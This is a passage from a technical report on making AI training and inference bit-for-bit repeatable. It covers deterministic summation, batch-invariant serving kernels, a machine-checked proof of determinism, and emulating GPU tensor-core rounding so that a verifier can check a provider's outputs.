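Repeatable summation slows some operations much more than others. A long plain sum spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units free for extra work, whereas matrix multiplication keeps them busy. In *CertiSum*, a paper on training that gives the same bits on different makers' chips, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a slowdown of up to 16 times for matrix multiplication with ExBLAS, a library of exact routines. They attribute such slowdowns to preparing every sum for the widest possible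 range of values, even when the actual numbers are close together.

### Integers and fixed point

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of one unit. With a unit of 0.1, the four numbers become 5120, 44, −5110 and 3. They add up to 57 units, or 5.7, in any order.

| Method | 512, 4.37, −511, 0.286 | 512, −511, 4.37, 0.286 | First order, between 2,000,000 and −2,000,000 | Second order, between 2,000,000 and −2,000,000 |
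|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 5.29 | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensated | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.29 | 5.66 |
| Binned, three bins | 5.65 | 5.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact accumulator | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Fixed point, unit 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Each of the last three methods gives the same result whatever the order of addition, but their results differ from one another: 5.65, 5.66 and 5.7. Because these values have unrelated hashes, the prover and the verifier must use the same method, and a record of the computation must name it.

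The result of an integer sum does not depend on the order of addition, even when a running total overflows, as long as overflow wraps around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, which covers −128 to 127, 100 + 100 wraps to −56, and subtracting 100 wraps back to the correct answer, 100. Saturating arithmetic stops at the limit instead, so 100 + 100 gives 127 and subtracting 100 then gives 27, while subtracting first gives 100. The result of a sum that saturates can therefore depend on order, as it can in floating point.

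The difficulty with fixed point is choosing the unit. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), a paper on small neural networks for microcontrollers, reports that using one unit for the whole model lost up to a factor of eight in resolution for the weights, whose sizes spanned four orders of magnitude. Most quantized models instead use a separate scale for each matrix or block of weights. However, *I-LLM* (2024) points out that earlier methods typically still did the expensive operations in floating point. Integer arithmetic can make results repeatable without special effort. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs from 8-bit models on different ARM processor designs, even though the software ran different kernels on them.

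Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, uses exact integer arithmetic for an entire language model. Karim's program, tritify, converts the weights once to integers with 265,720 levels on each side of zero. It multiplies them as 32-bit integers and adds the products in 64-bit totals, which are wide enough to avoid overflow at the sizes real models use. It rescales each result by an integer multiplication and a shift, with a prescribed rounding rule. Normalization uses an integer square root, and exponentials come from lookup tables that the program builds in advance.

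Karim ran a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on an ARM processor (Apple M3 Max) and an x86 processor (AMD EPYC). Both produced the same SHA-256 hash of the model's output scores for 512 tokens. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, also gave identical hashes at every layer whether it ran on one computer or was split across three.

The absence of floating point does not by itself explain these matches. Karim stresses that the program must also fix the integer width, overflow handling, rounding and order of operations. Avoiding floating point is also not strictly necessary, since two dissimilar chips in the microcontroller study produced matching predictions by emulating floating-point arithmetic in software.

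Tritify's integer model is also a different program from the original, so its hash cannot be used to check what a provider's floating-point version computed. On the 512-token test, the two versions predicted the same next token at 509 positions. The provider would have to run the integer version from the start, which takes a lot of memory and time. GLM-4.5-Air's integer weights take up 427 gigabytes, twice as much as 16-bit weights would. Even with its fastest settings, tritify took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with the half-billion-parameter model. Karim does not claim a gain in speed, and has shown agreement between a CPU and a GPU only for a single matrix multiplication.

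### Elementary functions and random numbers

Even with repeatable sums, two chips can produce different results if they return different values for the same exponential. One remedy is correct rounding, which requires a function to always return the representable number nearest to the true value, so each input has only one right answer. This is hard when the true value is almost exactly halfway between two representable numbers. For example, if the true value is 2.34500001, a program working to three digits must calculate at least nine to determine that the answer is 2.35 and not 2.34.

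Correct rounding is easier at low precision. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns, so a table can hold the correct answer for each. FP32 has about 4.3 billion, too many for a practical table but few enough to test one by one. In either case, the software has to bypass the GPU's fast circuits for exponentials and reciprocals, which do not round correctly.

A verifier does not strictly need correct rounding, because two machines that use the same slightly inaccurate table also agree. tritify works this way. Its table for GELU, a function that many networks apply to their internal numbers, is off by up to 0.00005, but the error is the same on every machine.

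Random numbers must also match from run to run. A conventional generator such as the Mersenne Twister keeps a state of 624 integers that changes as it produces numbers, so the number a thread receives depends on how many draws came before. Counter-based generators, the kind Donaghy and colleagues used for Open-1B, avoid this dependence. Philox, for example, computes each number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any thread can compute the millionth number without generating the earlier ones.

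Recording the generator's name and seed is not enough, however. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the Mersenne Twister and Philox from four Python libraries with the original algorithms. Several matched, but PyTorch's Philox did not, even when it started from the same complete internal state. A verifier therefore needs the prover's implementation or one that gives the same sequence. Turning these numbers into bell-curve noise can also involve logarithms and cosines, and then both sides need matching versions of those functions too.

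### What carries over to matrix units

Most of the additions in a language model happen inside tensor cores, or equivalent units on other makers' chips, where software cannot change the order or the rounding. A fixed summation tree therefore controls only the additions outside these units. Rhyner and colleagues point out that different makers' chips round intermediate results differently in low-precision multiplication, so adding in the same order can still give different bits. Compensated summation needs the rounding error of each addition, but the unit returns only a total, so this method does not work there either. A long accumulator would have to replace the unit's own adder.

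Integer summation carries over well to matrix units, many of which can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 32-bit total. The largest possible product is 16,384, so a sum of up to 131,071 products cannot overflow, and the way the chip groups the additions does not affect the result.

Floating-point units can also give order-independent results if the numbers are simple enough to add without rounding. CertiSum uses this for MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. The numbers before scaling are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Their products are multiples of a quarter and no larger than 36, or 144 quarters. The unit adds them in FP32, which represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If all the scales were equal, it could add more than 116,000 of the largest products without rounding.

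Real blocks have different scales, so Rhyner and colleagues check the actual numbers. They express all the products of a sum in one common unit and require their absolute values to total less than 2²⁴, so that no partial sum can exceed that limit in any order. On web text, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications met the condition. Calculating this total for every result would be slow, so the program records the sum of the absolute values and the largest value in each row when it converts the numbers to 4 bits. Multiplying one row's sum by the other row's largest value gives an upper bound on the total. If that bound is too high, the program tries tighter ones, and if these fail too, it recomputes the result exactly. It uses the exact kernels from the start for attention and nearly all the multiplications that produce weight corrections, because these seldom pass the check.

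Even exact addition can give a different result if the terms change. Splitting a matrix among more GPUs could put its numbers into different blocks, with different scales and different 4-bit values. CertiSum assigns blocks by position in the whole matrix, and it combines the subtotals from all the GPUs before rounding the result.

In a 200-step test of CertiSum with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200 produced bit-identical weights and optimizer state. With the makers' own kernels, the training losses, which measure the model's prediction errors, differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text and at most 13%. On the AMD chips, CertiSum made training steps with larger inputs take 12–61% longer than similar 4-bit training without exact sums. It was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training, and up to 1.24 times as fast. Steps took 16–22%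 longer on computer code than on web text.

The method assumes that when FP32 can represent a total exactly, the matrix unit returns it unchanged. A unit that kept fewer digits internally could break the guarantee. Rhyner and colleagues expect the 8-bit relative of MXFP4 to pass the check less often, which would shift more work to the slow kernels. In BF16, the product of two numbers can take up 16 of FP32's 24 binary digits, leaving only eight for differences in size between products and for the growth of the sum, so few long sums would pass. A programmer can split BF16 numbers into shorter pieces that the unit multiplies and adds exactly, much as binned summation does, but three pieces per number can mean nine matrix multiplications instead of one. Without this splitting, a verifier who wants to match a BF16 computation bit for bit has to use the same kind of chip or imitate its rounding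 in software.

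## Serving language models with repeatable outputs

On a single kind of chip, a server can fail to repeat an answer mainly because its traffic changes the batch size. A prover can either record the batch size for every pass or use batch-invariant kernels, which let a verifier rerun one request by itself without that record. Horace He's article for Thinking Machines presented a set of these kernels in September 2025. Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, offered them as an option, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its own.

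### Freezing the order of addition

In a forward pass, the batch can affect the sums in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Fast kernels for these operations adapt to the amount of work, but batch-invariant kernels can adapt less.

Normalization adds up the squares of the numbers that represent a token and uses the total to rescale those numbers. The usual kernel gives each token to one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn and no sum changes. If there are fewer, a fast kernel may split one token's sum among several cores, which changes the rounding. The split therefore has to be the same for every batch size. In *Notes & Learnings*, a commentary on Horace He's article, Zhang (2025) describes two ways to do this. The kernel can leave the spare cores idle, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway, or it can split every sum the same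 way regardless of the number of tokens. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) timed two batch-invariant versions against SGLang's standard kernel. The Thinking Machines version was up to 50% slower, and a simpler one in Python took up to seven times as long.

A matrix multiplication kernel has to keep the same tensor-core instruction and divide each sum the same way. The simplest solution is to use one configuration for matrices of every size. In BF16, the Thinking Machines code always computes results in 128-by-128 tiles, works through each sum 64 products at a time and never uses split-K. When only a few requests are generating text, most rows of such a tile are empty and many cores are idle.

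Gond and colleagues measured a peak of 527 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's library and 194 trillion for this kernel, or 63% less. Invariance probably accounts for only part of that difference. The kernel also didn't use several recent hardware features that NVIDIA's library uses, and split-K, the main technique that invariance rules out, helps mostly with small batches rather than at peak speed.

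When a batch-invariant attention kernel splits a request's stored tokens into parts, it fixes the size of each part rather than the number of parts. With parts of 2,048 tokens, a request of 6,000 tokens always has two full parts and one of 1,904, whatever else is in the batch. The server must also write the keys and values of new tokens into storage before the kernel starts, so that the kernel reads old and new tokens as one sequence and divides them in the same place every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* attributes most of the slowdown in SGLang's deterministic mode to its attention and matrix multiplication kernels.

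### SGLang's deterministic mode

Even with invariant kernels, outputs can vary if the server splits the same prompt differently from run to run. SGLang reads long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, and a chunk can contain text from several requests. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut in the second would fall somewhere else. SGLang's developers changed the rule so that it cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. In this example, the first chunk now includes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt, and the other 144 go in the next chunk.

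They also made sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. They replaced PyTorch's usual sampling function, whose results depend on the batch, with one that adds noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A hash function computes the noise from a seed that the user supplies with the request, so the same scores and seed always produce the same token. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the chance the model assigned to it.

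In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave only one. LMSYS measured the slowdown with 256 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H200. With the two faster attention kernels, the deterministic mode took 24–46% longer than the normal mode, or 34% on average. With a third kernel, it took 45–55% longer. LMSYS puts the slowdown of the original Thinking Machines version at 61.5%.

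These percentages refer to time, while other groups report throughput, the number of tokens per second. Taking 34% longer reduces throughput by about 26%. Gond and colleagues found throughput losses of 24–36% for SGLang's deterministic mode with a Llama model on an H100, so the two sets of measurements roughly agree.

At release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models and worked on at most two GPUs. Two GPUs cause no difficulty because combining their subtotals takes a single addition, and a + b equals b + a even in floating point. With four GPUs, the order of the additions can change the result, and in the common ring method, where each GPU passes subtotals to its neighbour, that order depends on where a number sits in the batch.

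### One tree for any number of GPUs

Fixing the order of additions on four GPUs would still not make their result match the result from two GPUs. A verifier with fewer GPUs than the prover would need sums that come out the same however many GPUs share them. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) achieve this in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* by using a single fixed tree of additions for both the work inside each GPU and the exchange between GPUs.

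Take a sum that consists of eight blocks, p1 to p8. An ordinary kernel on one GPU adds them in sequence, but two GPUs each add four blocks and then combine the subtotals:

One GPU: ((((((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4) + p5) + p6) + p7) + p8

Two GPUs: (((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4) + (((p5 + p6) + p7) + p8)

With a tree, both use the same grouping:

((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))

One GPU computes the whole expression, two GPUs compute half each, and four GPUs compute one of the innermost pairs each, so the only difference is which additions need data sent between GPUs. The method suits GPU counts that are powers of two, and Zhang and colleagues tested one, two, four and eight. Only two multiplications in each layer need it, the last in attention and the last in the block that follows. In the others, each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the results.

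Zhang and colleagues ran contest mathematics problems in 12 configurations, combining the four GPU counts with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 12 different answers to each AIME problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87 different answers per problem, and adding the tree reduced it to one. All 12 configurations used the same type of GPU, so the test does not cover differences between GPU types.

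The tree needs extra storage for intermediate totals, which slows the multiplication. At large batch sizes, the kernel reached about 120 trillion operations per second in BF16, compared with 190 trillion for NVIDIA's library. On four H20 GPUs, the full system took 22–63% longer than ordinary BF16 inference. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10–33 percentage points of the increase and the tree for 5–30. Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as unoptimized.

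### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those whose users do not care about repeatability. Gond and colleagues report that a server produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required deterministic output, SGLang had to run all eleven in its deterministic mode, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

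The serving system LLM-42 generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and corrects it afterwards. Rounding differences seldom change a token, so most of the text is already right. At intervals, the server runs the recent tokens through the model again in a pass of fixed size and compares the results. This check runs inside the server and protects against numerical drift but not against a dishonest provider.

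Suppose the server has finalized token 0 and a fast run has generated candidates for tokens 1, 2 and 3. The checking pass takes all four as input and predicts tokens 1 to 4 at once. If its first three predictions match the candidates, the server releases them together with token 4. If only token 1 matches, the server releases token 1 and the checking pass's prediction for token 2, discards the rest and resumes from there. Each check therefore adds at least one new token. Small errors in the fast run's keys and values could change later tokens, so the server also replaces them with those from the checking pass.

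The checking pass is repeatable because it always processes the same number of tokens, with padding if the text ends early. Most GPU kernels process every row of a matrix of a given size the same way, so a token's position in the pass does not affect its result. The method depends on this because a correction shifts the starting point of every later check.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU poorly, but the server discards more work after a mismatch in a longer check. In one test, it had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32-token checks and 46.4% with 256-token checks. Gond and colleagues get most of the GPU efficiency of long checks and the reduced waste of short ones by checking short stretches from several requests in one pass.

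In the example with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary server. When every request required deterministic output, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. In the prototype, each check briefly pauses all requests, and the server cannot reuse stored text between requests or between turns of a conversation.

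Selective determinism would save little in an audit by random sampling. If the verifier picks requests after the prover has answered them, the prover needs repeatable outputs for every request the verifier might pick.

### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

DeepSeek built batch invariance into its training and serving software. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers two mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Both models are far larger than the 8-billion-parameter models in most of the published tests.

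To deal with idle cores in attention, DeepSeek's engineers wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. For example, if a chip has 108 cores and each request occupies one core, the first 108 of 120 requests fill the chip, but the remaining 12 would leave 96 cores idle. The first kernel handles full rounds, with one core per request. The second spreads each leftover request over several cores, which exchange data through fast shared memory, and combines their results in the order a single core would have used. The server can therefore switch between kernels as traffic changes without changing the output bits. *Notes & Learnings* describes freezing one kernel configuration as trading speed for determinism, and DeepSeek's design avoids much of that slowdown by freezing only the order of addition.

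For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most cases. *DeepSeek-V4* states that other optimizations made the new kernels at least as fast as standard split-K in most major scenarios. It calls the overhead of batch invariance during decoding, the stage in which the model generates text, "negligible" but gives no measurement there. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek pays for its own computing and wrote these kernels for production, but it cannot be compared with the percentages for SGLang or the tree-based kernels.

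The same library makes the backward pass deterministic. In attention, each core adds its contributions to a separate buffer, and a final step sums the buffers in a fixed order instead of with atomic additions. In the mixture-of-experts layers, GPUs normally compete for places in a shared buffer, so DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sender its own space. One multiplication, with only 24 output columns, still needs split-K for very small batches, so a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. By itself, this step provides run-to-run determinism but not batch invariance.

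### A machine-checked proof of determinism

Tests can only show that a server repeated its answers under the conditions tested. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under more conditions than usual. They varied the batch and the size of the chunks in which the server read a prompt. They also compared tokens generated one by one with the same tokens read as part of a prompt, and fresh computation with reuse of stored text. In each case, they compared all the model's next-token scores bit by bit.

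On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every test. The fourth, SGLang with one of its attention kernels, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and reading text, because it uses different algorithms for the two. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, all four configurations failed at least some comparisons of every type. Some failures came from a kernel in which the length of the longest request in the batch determined whether to limit how far back each token could attend. This also changed the kernel's tiling, so one long request could change the exact bits computed for other requests in the batch. Qin and colleagues note that these mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the modes may still do what their developers intended. But a verifier who relied on a product setting labelled "deterministic" could wrongly accuse an honest prover.

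Vosti is an inference program that Qin and colleagues wrote together with a proof that it is deterministic. By their definition, this means that for a fixed model and set-up, any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state must produce identical scores and tokens at every position both reach. The definition does not mention batches or caches, so it covers any way of scheduling the work.

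The proof has two layers. The first covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages stored keys and values. The central claim of this layer is that every stored value equals, bit for bit, the value the program would compute by processing the same text from scratch. This is true at the start, when nothing is stored, and the proof shows that it stays true after every possible step of the engine. Reusing, deleting or recomputing stored values therefore cannot change an answer. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, checks this argument in about 53 seconds. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for a program of 14,000 lines.

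The engine proof depends on each kernel giving a token the same result whatever else is in the batch. The second layer establishes this with another tool, which compares two runs of a kernel, such as one with a single token and one with the same token in a large batch. The tool pairs the operations that affect that token and proves that they occur in the same order with the same inputs. It does not need to model rounding, because identical operations on identical inputs round the same way.

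Several components remain outside the proof, and a user has to trust them:

- the translation of the kernel guarantees into the form that Verus uses, and the match between the two layers' descriptions of the data;
- the kernel-checking tool itself, including the way it translates kernels and poses questions to an automated solver;
- the compiler that turns the kernels into machine code, and the GPU that runs them.

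The proof for attention also assumes all the numbers are finite. The kernel gives a weight of zero to tokens it should ignore, but zero times infinity is not zero. Vosti does not check for infinities while it runs.

Determinism also does not guarantee correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism. Vosti runs on one GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but read prompts more slowly. In a simulated session with an AI agent, it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

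All six designs require a rerun to use the same GPU model and software as the original run. The measurements come from different language models, chips and workloads, so the designs' overheads can be compared only roughly.

| Design | What stays fixed | What can vary without changing the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels | One matrix configuration; the size of attention parts | Batch size | 61.5% slowdown, as cited by LMSYS |
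| SGLang's deterministic mode | The same, and the places where it may cut prompts | Batch size and the mix of prompts | 24–46% more time than SGLang's normal mode, with the two faster attention kernels |
| Tree-based kernels | One tree of additions within and between GPUs | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22–63% more time than ordinary BF16 inference |
| LLM-42 | The size of the checking pass | Batch size while generating | 2% less throughput than the normal mode, with one deterministic request in 11 |
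| DeepSeek-V4 | The order of addition, across two attention kernels | Batch size and position in the batch | "Negligible" for decoding, with no figure |
| Vosti | Kernels and settings for each model and set-up | Batch, prompt chunks and reuse of stored text | Slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang; generates 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

### Why developers want repeatable outputs

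Debugging was one of the main reasons these teams built their software, and none of them built it for inspectors. A fault that appears only with certain batches is hard to find if engineers cannot recreate the batch, and a test that compares outputs before and after a software change is useless if the outputs vary anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that determinism makes it easier to trace the numerical cause of training problems such as a sudden jump in the loss.

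Reinforcement learning provides a stronger commercial motive. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference program such as vLLM and calculate the updates with separate training software. In the simplest version, an answer a with reward R(a) changes the weights by

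μ · R(a) · ∇ log p(a),

where μ is the step size and ∇ log p(a) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The method assumes that the p in this formula is the probability with which the model actually chose the answer. If the two programs round differently, the training software calculates a slightly different p, and the model in effect learns from answers that another model wrote. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can send a token to different experts.

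Zhang and colleagues installed their kernels in both programs. vLLM ran across four GPUs, while the training software computed each sum on one, and the two programs' probabilities matched exactly. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. It solved 73% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single small model on an easy set of problems. Developers also have remedies that need less computation, such as giving less weight to answers on which the two programs disagree.

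Repeatable inference can also make a whole reinforcement learning run repeatable if the training software is deterministic too. LMSYS combined SGLang with a training program called slime and obtained identical curves from two runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. This required an older attention kernel with a deterministic backward pass, and deterministic settings in PyTorch and in the software that connects the GPUs.

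Some problems that determinism would solve can be solved another way with less computation. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt a model in the middle of an answer to free GPUs for urgent work. Restarting the answer from scratch would bias training toward short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. Deterministic inference with a fixed seed would remove this bias, because the second attempt would reproduce the first. DeepSeek instead saves every token as the model writes it and continues from there, which avoids generating the same text twice.

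Commercial demand will probably keep producing servers that give repeatable answers as traffic changes, but a verifier with different hardware may not be able to check those answers. A developer who owns both the sampling and the training machines can often use the same type of GPU for both, so they have less reason to make different types of chips produce identical outputs.

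## Reproducing a GPU's rounding on other hardware

A verifier with a different kind of chip can check an answer bit for bit by using software that imitates the rounding of the prover's chip. The prover keeps its ordinary fast kernels and only has to record the settings that affect the result. The imitation is much slower than the original run, but a verifier who checks a small sample can tolerate that.

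The software has to copy every rounding step. Most of these steps take place in tensor cores, and neither NVIDIA nor AMD documents exactly how its circuits round. Several research groups have worked out the rounding behavior by experiment, multiplying small matrices with entries chosen so that different designs would give different results.

### How a tensor core adds

A tensor core adds a group of products in one operation. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps on NVIDIA's chips. The circuit finds the largest exponent in the group, aligns the other terms to it, cuts off all digits below a fixed number of places and adds the shortened terms exactly. It then shortens the total to fit the output format. The result therefore depends on how the terms are grouped, but not on their order within a group.

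How a circuit groups terms can change their sum, as an example with three-digit decimal numbers shows. If 512, 4.37, −511 and 0.286 are in one group, the largest term sets the unit to 1, so the circuit drops the fractions and adds 512 + 4 − 511 + 0 = 5. If 512 and −511 are grouped first, they leave 1. The next group can then use a unit of 0.01, which gives 1 + 4.37 + 0.28 = 5.65. The exact total is 5.656.

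### Hawkeye's probes

Badash and colleagues designed Hawkeye to recompute NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Its probes use 16×16 matrices. Each entry of the result is the sum of 16 products and a running total from earlier calculations. One probe multiplies 2,047 by 2,047, and the GPU returned the exact answer, 4,190,209, which is far above FP16's largest value. This shows that the GPU adds products to the sum at full precision.

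To find the groups, Badash and colleagues gave a subset of the 17 terms large values that cancelled and made all the other terms tiny. They then repeated the calculation with zeros in place of the large values. When a large number shares a group with a tiny one, the tiny one falls below the last place and disappears, so the two results differ. The results match only if the chip adds the subset by itself before adding anything else.

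Badash and colleagues tested every subset of the running total and the 16 products. On Ampere, the design of NVIDIA's A100, the only subset of more than one term that passed was the running total with the first eight products. The A100 adds those nine terms first, then adds the result to the other eight products. On Hopper, the design of the H100, the running total and all 16 products form a single group. Xie and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing pairs of positions instead. They placed a large number and its negative among equal tiny numbers, and the result showed how many tiny numbers the chip had added after the large pair cancelled.

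To measure precision, Badash and colleagues next put the products 1 and −1 in a group with a third product and made the third smaller until it no longer appeared in the result. The smallest value that still appeared was 2⁻²⁴ on Ampere and 2⁻²⁵ on Hopper. Ampere therefore keeps 24 binary places below the leading position of the largest term, and Hopper keeps 25.

Tests on Ampere also showed that the circuit cuts off digits beyond the last place. A third product worth three-quarters of a unit in the last place came out as 0, whereas rounding to the nearest value would have given a full unit. A negative product of half a unit also gave 0, which rules out always rounding down. The circuit also cuts off extra digits when it converts the total to FP32. Adding 3 to 2.25 × 2²⁴ left the larger number unchanged, although the nearest FP32 value to the true sum was 4 higher.

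Another probe tests whether the chip converts products of 2 or more to standard floating-point form before adding them. In that form, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 becomes 1.125 × 2, and the higher exponent would double the unit for the whole group. Badash and colleagues put 2.25, −2.25 and 2⁻²⁴ in one group, and the sum retained 2⁻²⁴, so the chip adds the products before converting them.

Two equal products can therefore affect a sum differently. On the older V100, for example, adding 2⁻²³ twice to 2.25 gives 2.25 + 2⁻²² if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25 (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*).

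The remaining probes use very small numbers (subnormals). The chip does not normalize their products either, so smaller terms in the same group lose digits sooner. BF16 products can be too small for FP32 to represent, but the exponent that sets the unit never falls below −132 on Ampere or −133 on Hopper.

### One sum on two chips

The recovered models predict different answers for some simple sums, such as one in which the first eight products include 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the second eight include 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), and everything else is zero.

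Ampere, first eight: 2²⁰ − 2²⁰ = 0

Ampere, second eight: 0 + 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰

Hopper, all sixteen: 2²⁰ − 2²⁰ + 0 = 0

When Hopper adds 2²⁰, −2²⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰, the largest term sets the unit to 2²⁰⁻²⁵ = 2⁻⁵, so the circuit cuts 2⁻¹⁰ to zero before adding. Ampere keeps 2⁻¹⁰ because the large products have already cancelled when it is added. If all three products were among the first eight, Ampere would lose the small one too. Hopper is sometimes more accurate because it keeps an extra binary place. For example, with 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵ in the same group, Hopper returns 2⁻²⁵ and Ampere returns 0.

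Badash and colleagues, like Khattak and Mikaitis, found that the L40S has the same structure as the A100. This conflicts with the opening example of *Hawkeye*, in which the products 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001 add up to 0.0020 on an A100 but to 0 on an L40S. In the recovered model, the smallest increment kept when adding to 65504 is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195, so both chips should drop the small products and return 0. Hopper's increment is half that size, and its model gives 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020, so the A100 figure may have come from a Hopper chip. Language models produce different numbers on an A100 and an L40S, but for 16-bit inputs the cause must lie outside the tensor cores.

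### How far the models can be trusted

Badash and colleagues built their findings into a simulator and compared it with real chips on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Every bit matched across the 25.6 million resulting numbers (256 per multiplication). The simulator took 41–53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, whereas a data-centre GPU needs less than a millisecond.

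Khattak and Mikaitis found that random tests can miss rare behaviour. Their first models, built from targeted probes alone, gave wrong results for 9–23% of random 16-bit inputs of ordinary size because none of the probes tested for the delayed conversion to standard form. The corrected models still mishandled very small products, which they learned only when a user reported it on GitHub. In a test with tiny inputs, this fault affected at most 0.006% of results.

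The final versions matched 11 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the B200, in every test, most of which used 10 million random inputs. Nobody can test all possible inputs, since 16 products of 8-bit numbers alone allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations. But Hawkeye's probes cover both features that Khattak and Mikaitis had missed, and Xie and colleagues' models also matched the chips on more than a million random inputs for each instruction. Agreement among three groups that used different tests is good evidence that the models are right for ordinary values.

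### Emulating a whole language model

Hawkeye's tests do not cover attention or the kernels that real models use. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built an emulator that covers both. It runs entirely on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the numbers inside the model. Its tensor-core arithmetic follows the models by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie and colleagues.

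Cankaya ran every possible input for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots through the GPU's special circuits and saved the outputs. The table for exponentials is 4 gigabytes. With these tables, the verifier does not need a GPU.

Reproducing a matrix multiplication requires the kernel's exact sequence of additions, because the running total is added along with each new group and can set that group's unit. Cankaya began with CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with public source code. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, whose code is closed, but cuBLAS has an interface that reports which kernel it would use for matrices of a given shape. Cankaya used this interface to catalogue the kernels for each GPU model, and matched each kernel to one of four orders of addition.

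The choice of library sometimes made a large difference. On an L40 with a 256-token input, CUTLASS and cuBLAS produced different values for 71% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication, typically differing by one or two units in the last place. An emulator that copied the wrong library would have caused an honest prover to fail verification.

Attention was the hardest part to reproduce. The emulator copies FlashAttention-2, a popular kernel that combines all the steps of attention in one program. The kernel turns each score s into a weight 2^(s − m), where m is the highest score so far. Because the kernel reads the scores in blocks, m can rise partway through. If m rises from 3 to 4.5, the kernel multiplies its running sums by 2^(3 − 4.5), or about 0.354. Rescaling introduces rounding, so the emulator has to process the same blocks in the same order. It also has to fuse the same multiplications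 and additions as the compiler, and round to BF16 wherever the GPU writes results to memory.

Cankaya compared the emulator with an A100 running Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 tokens. In the attention block of one layer, all 71 million numbers matched exactly. The feed-forward block, the other main part of a layer, also matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when those GPUs used CUTLASS.

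Cankaya emulated all 36 layers of the model for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens on an A100 and again found no differences. These inputs are short, but the test is still demanding because an error in an early layer would usually spread through all the later ones.

### The five facts a prover must record

The emulator can reproduce a result only if the verifier knows how the prover computed it. Cankaya lists five facts:

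1. The GPU model, which determines how the tensor cores group and round and which function tables apply.
2. The exact weights, in the number format that the service used.
3. How the prover divided the model among its GPUs, recorded separately for reading prompts and for generating text.
4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every pass through the model.

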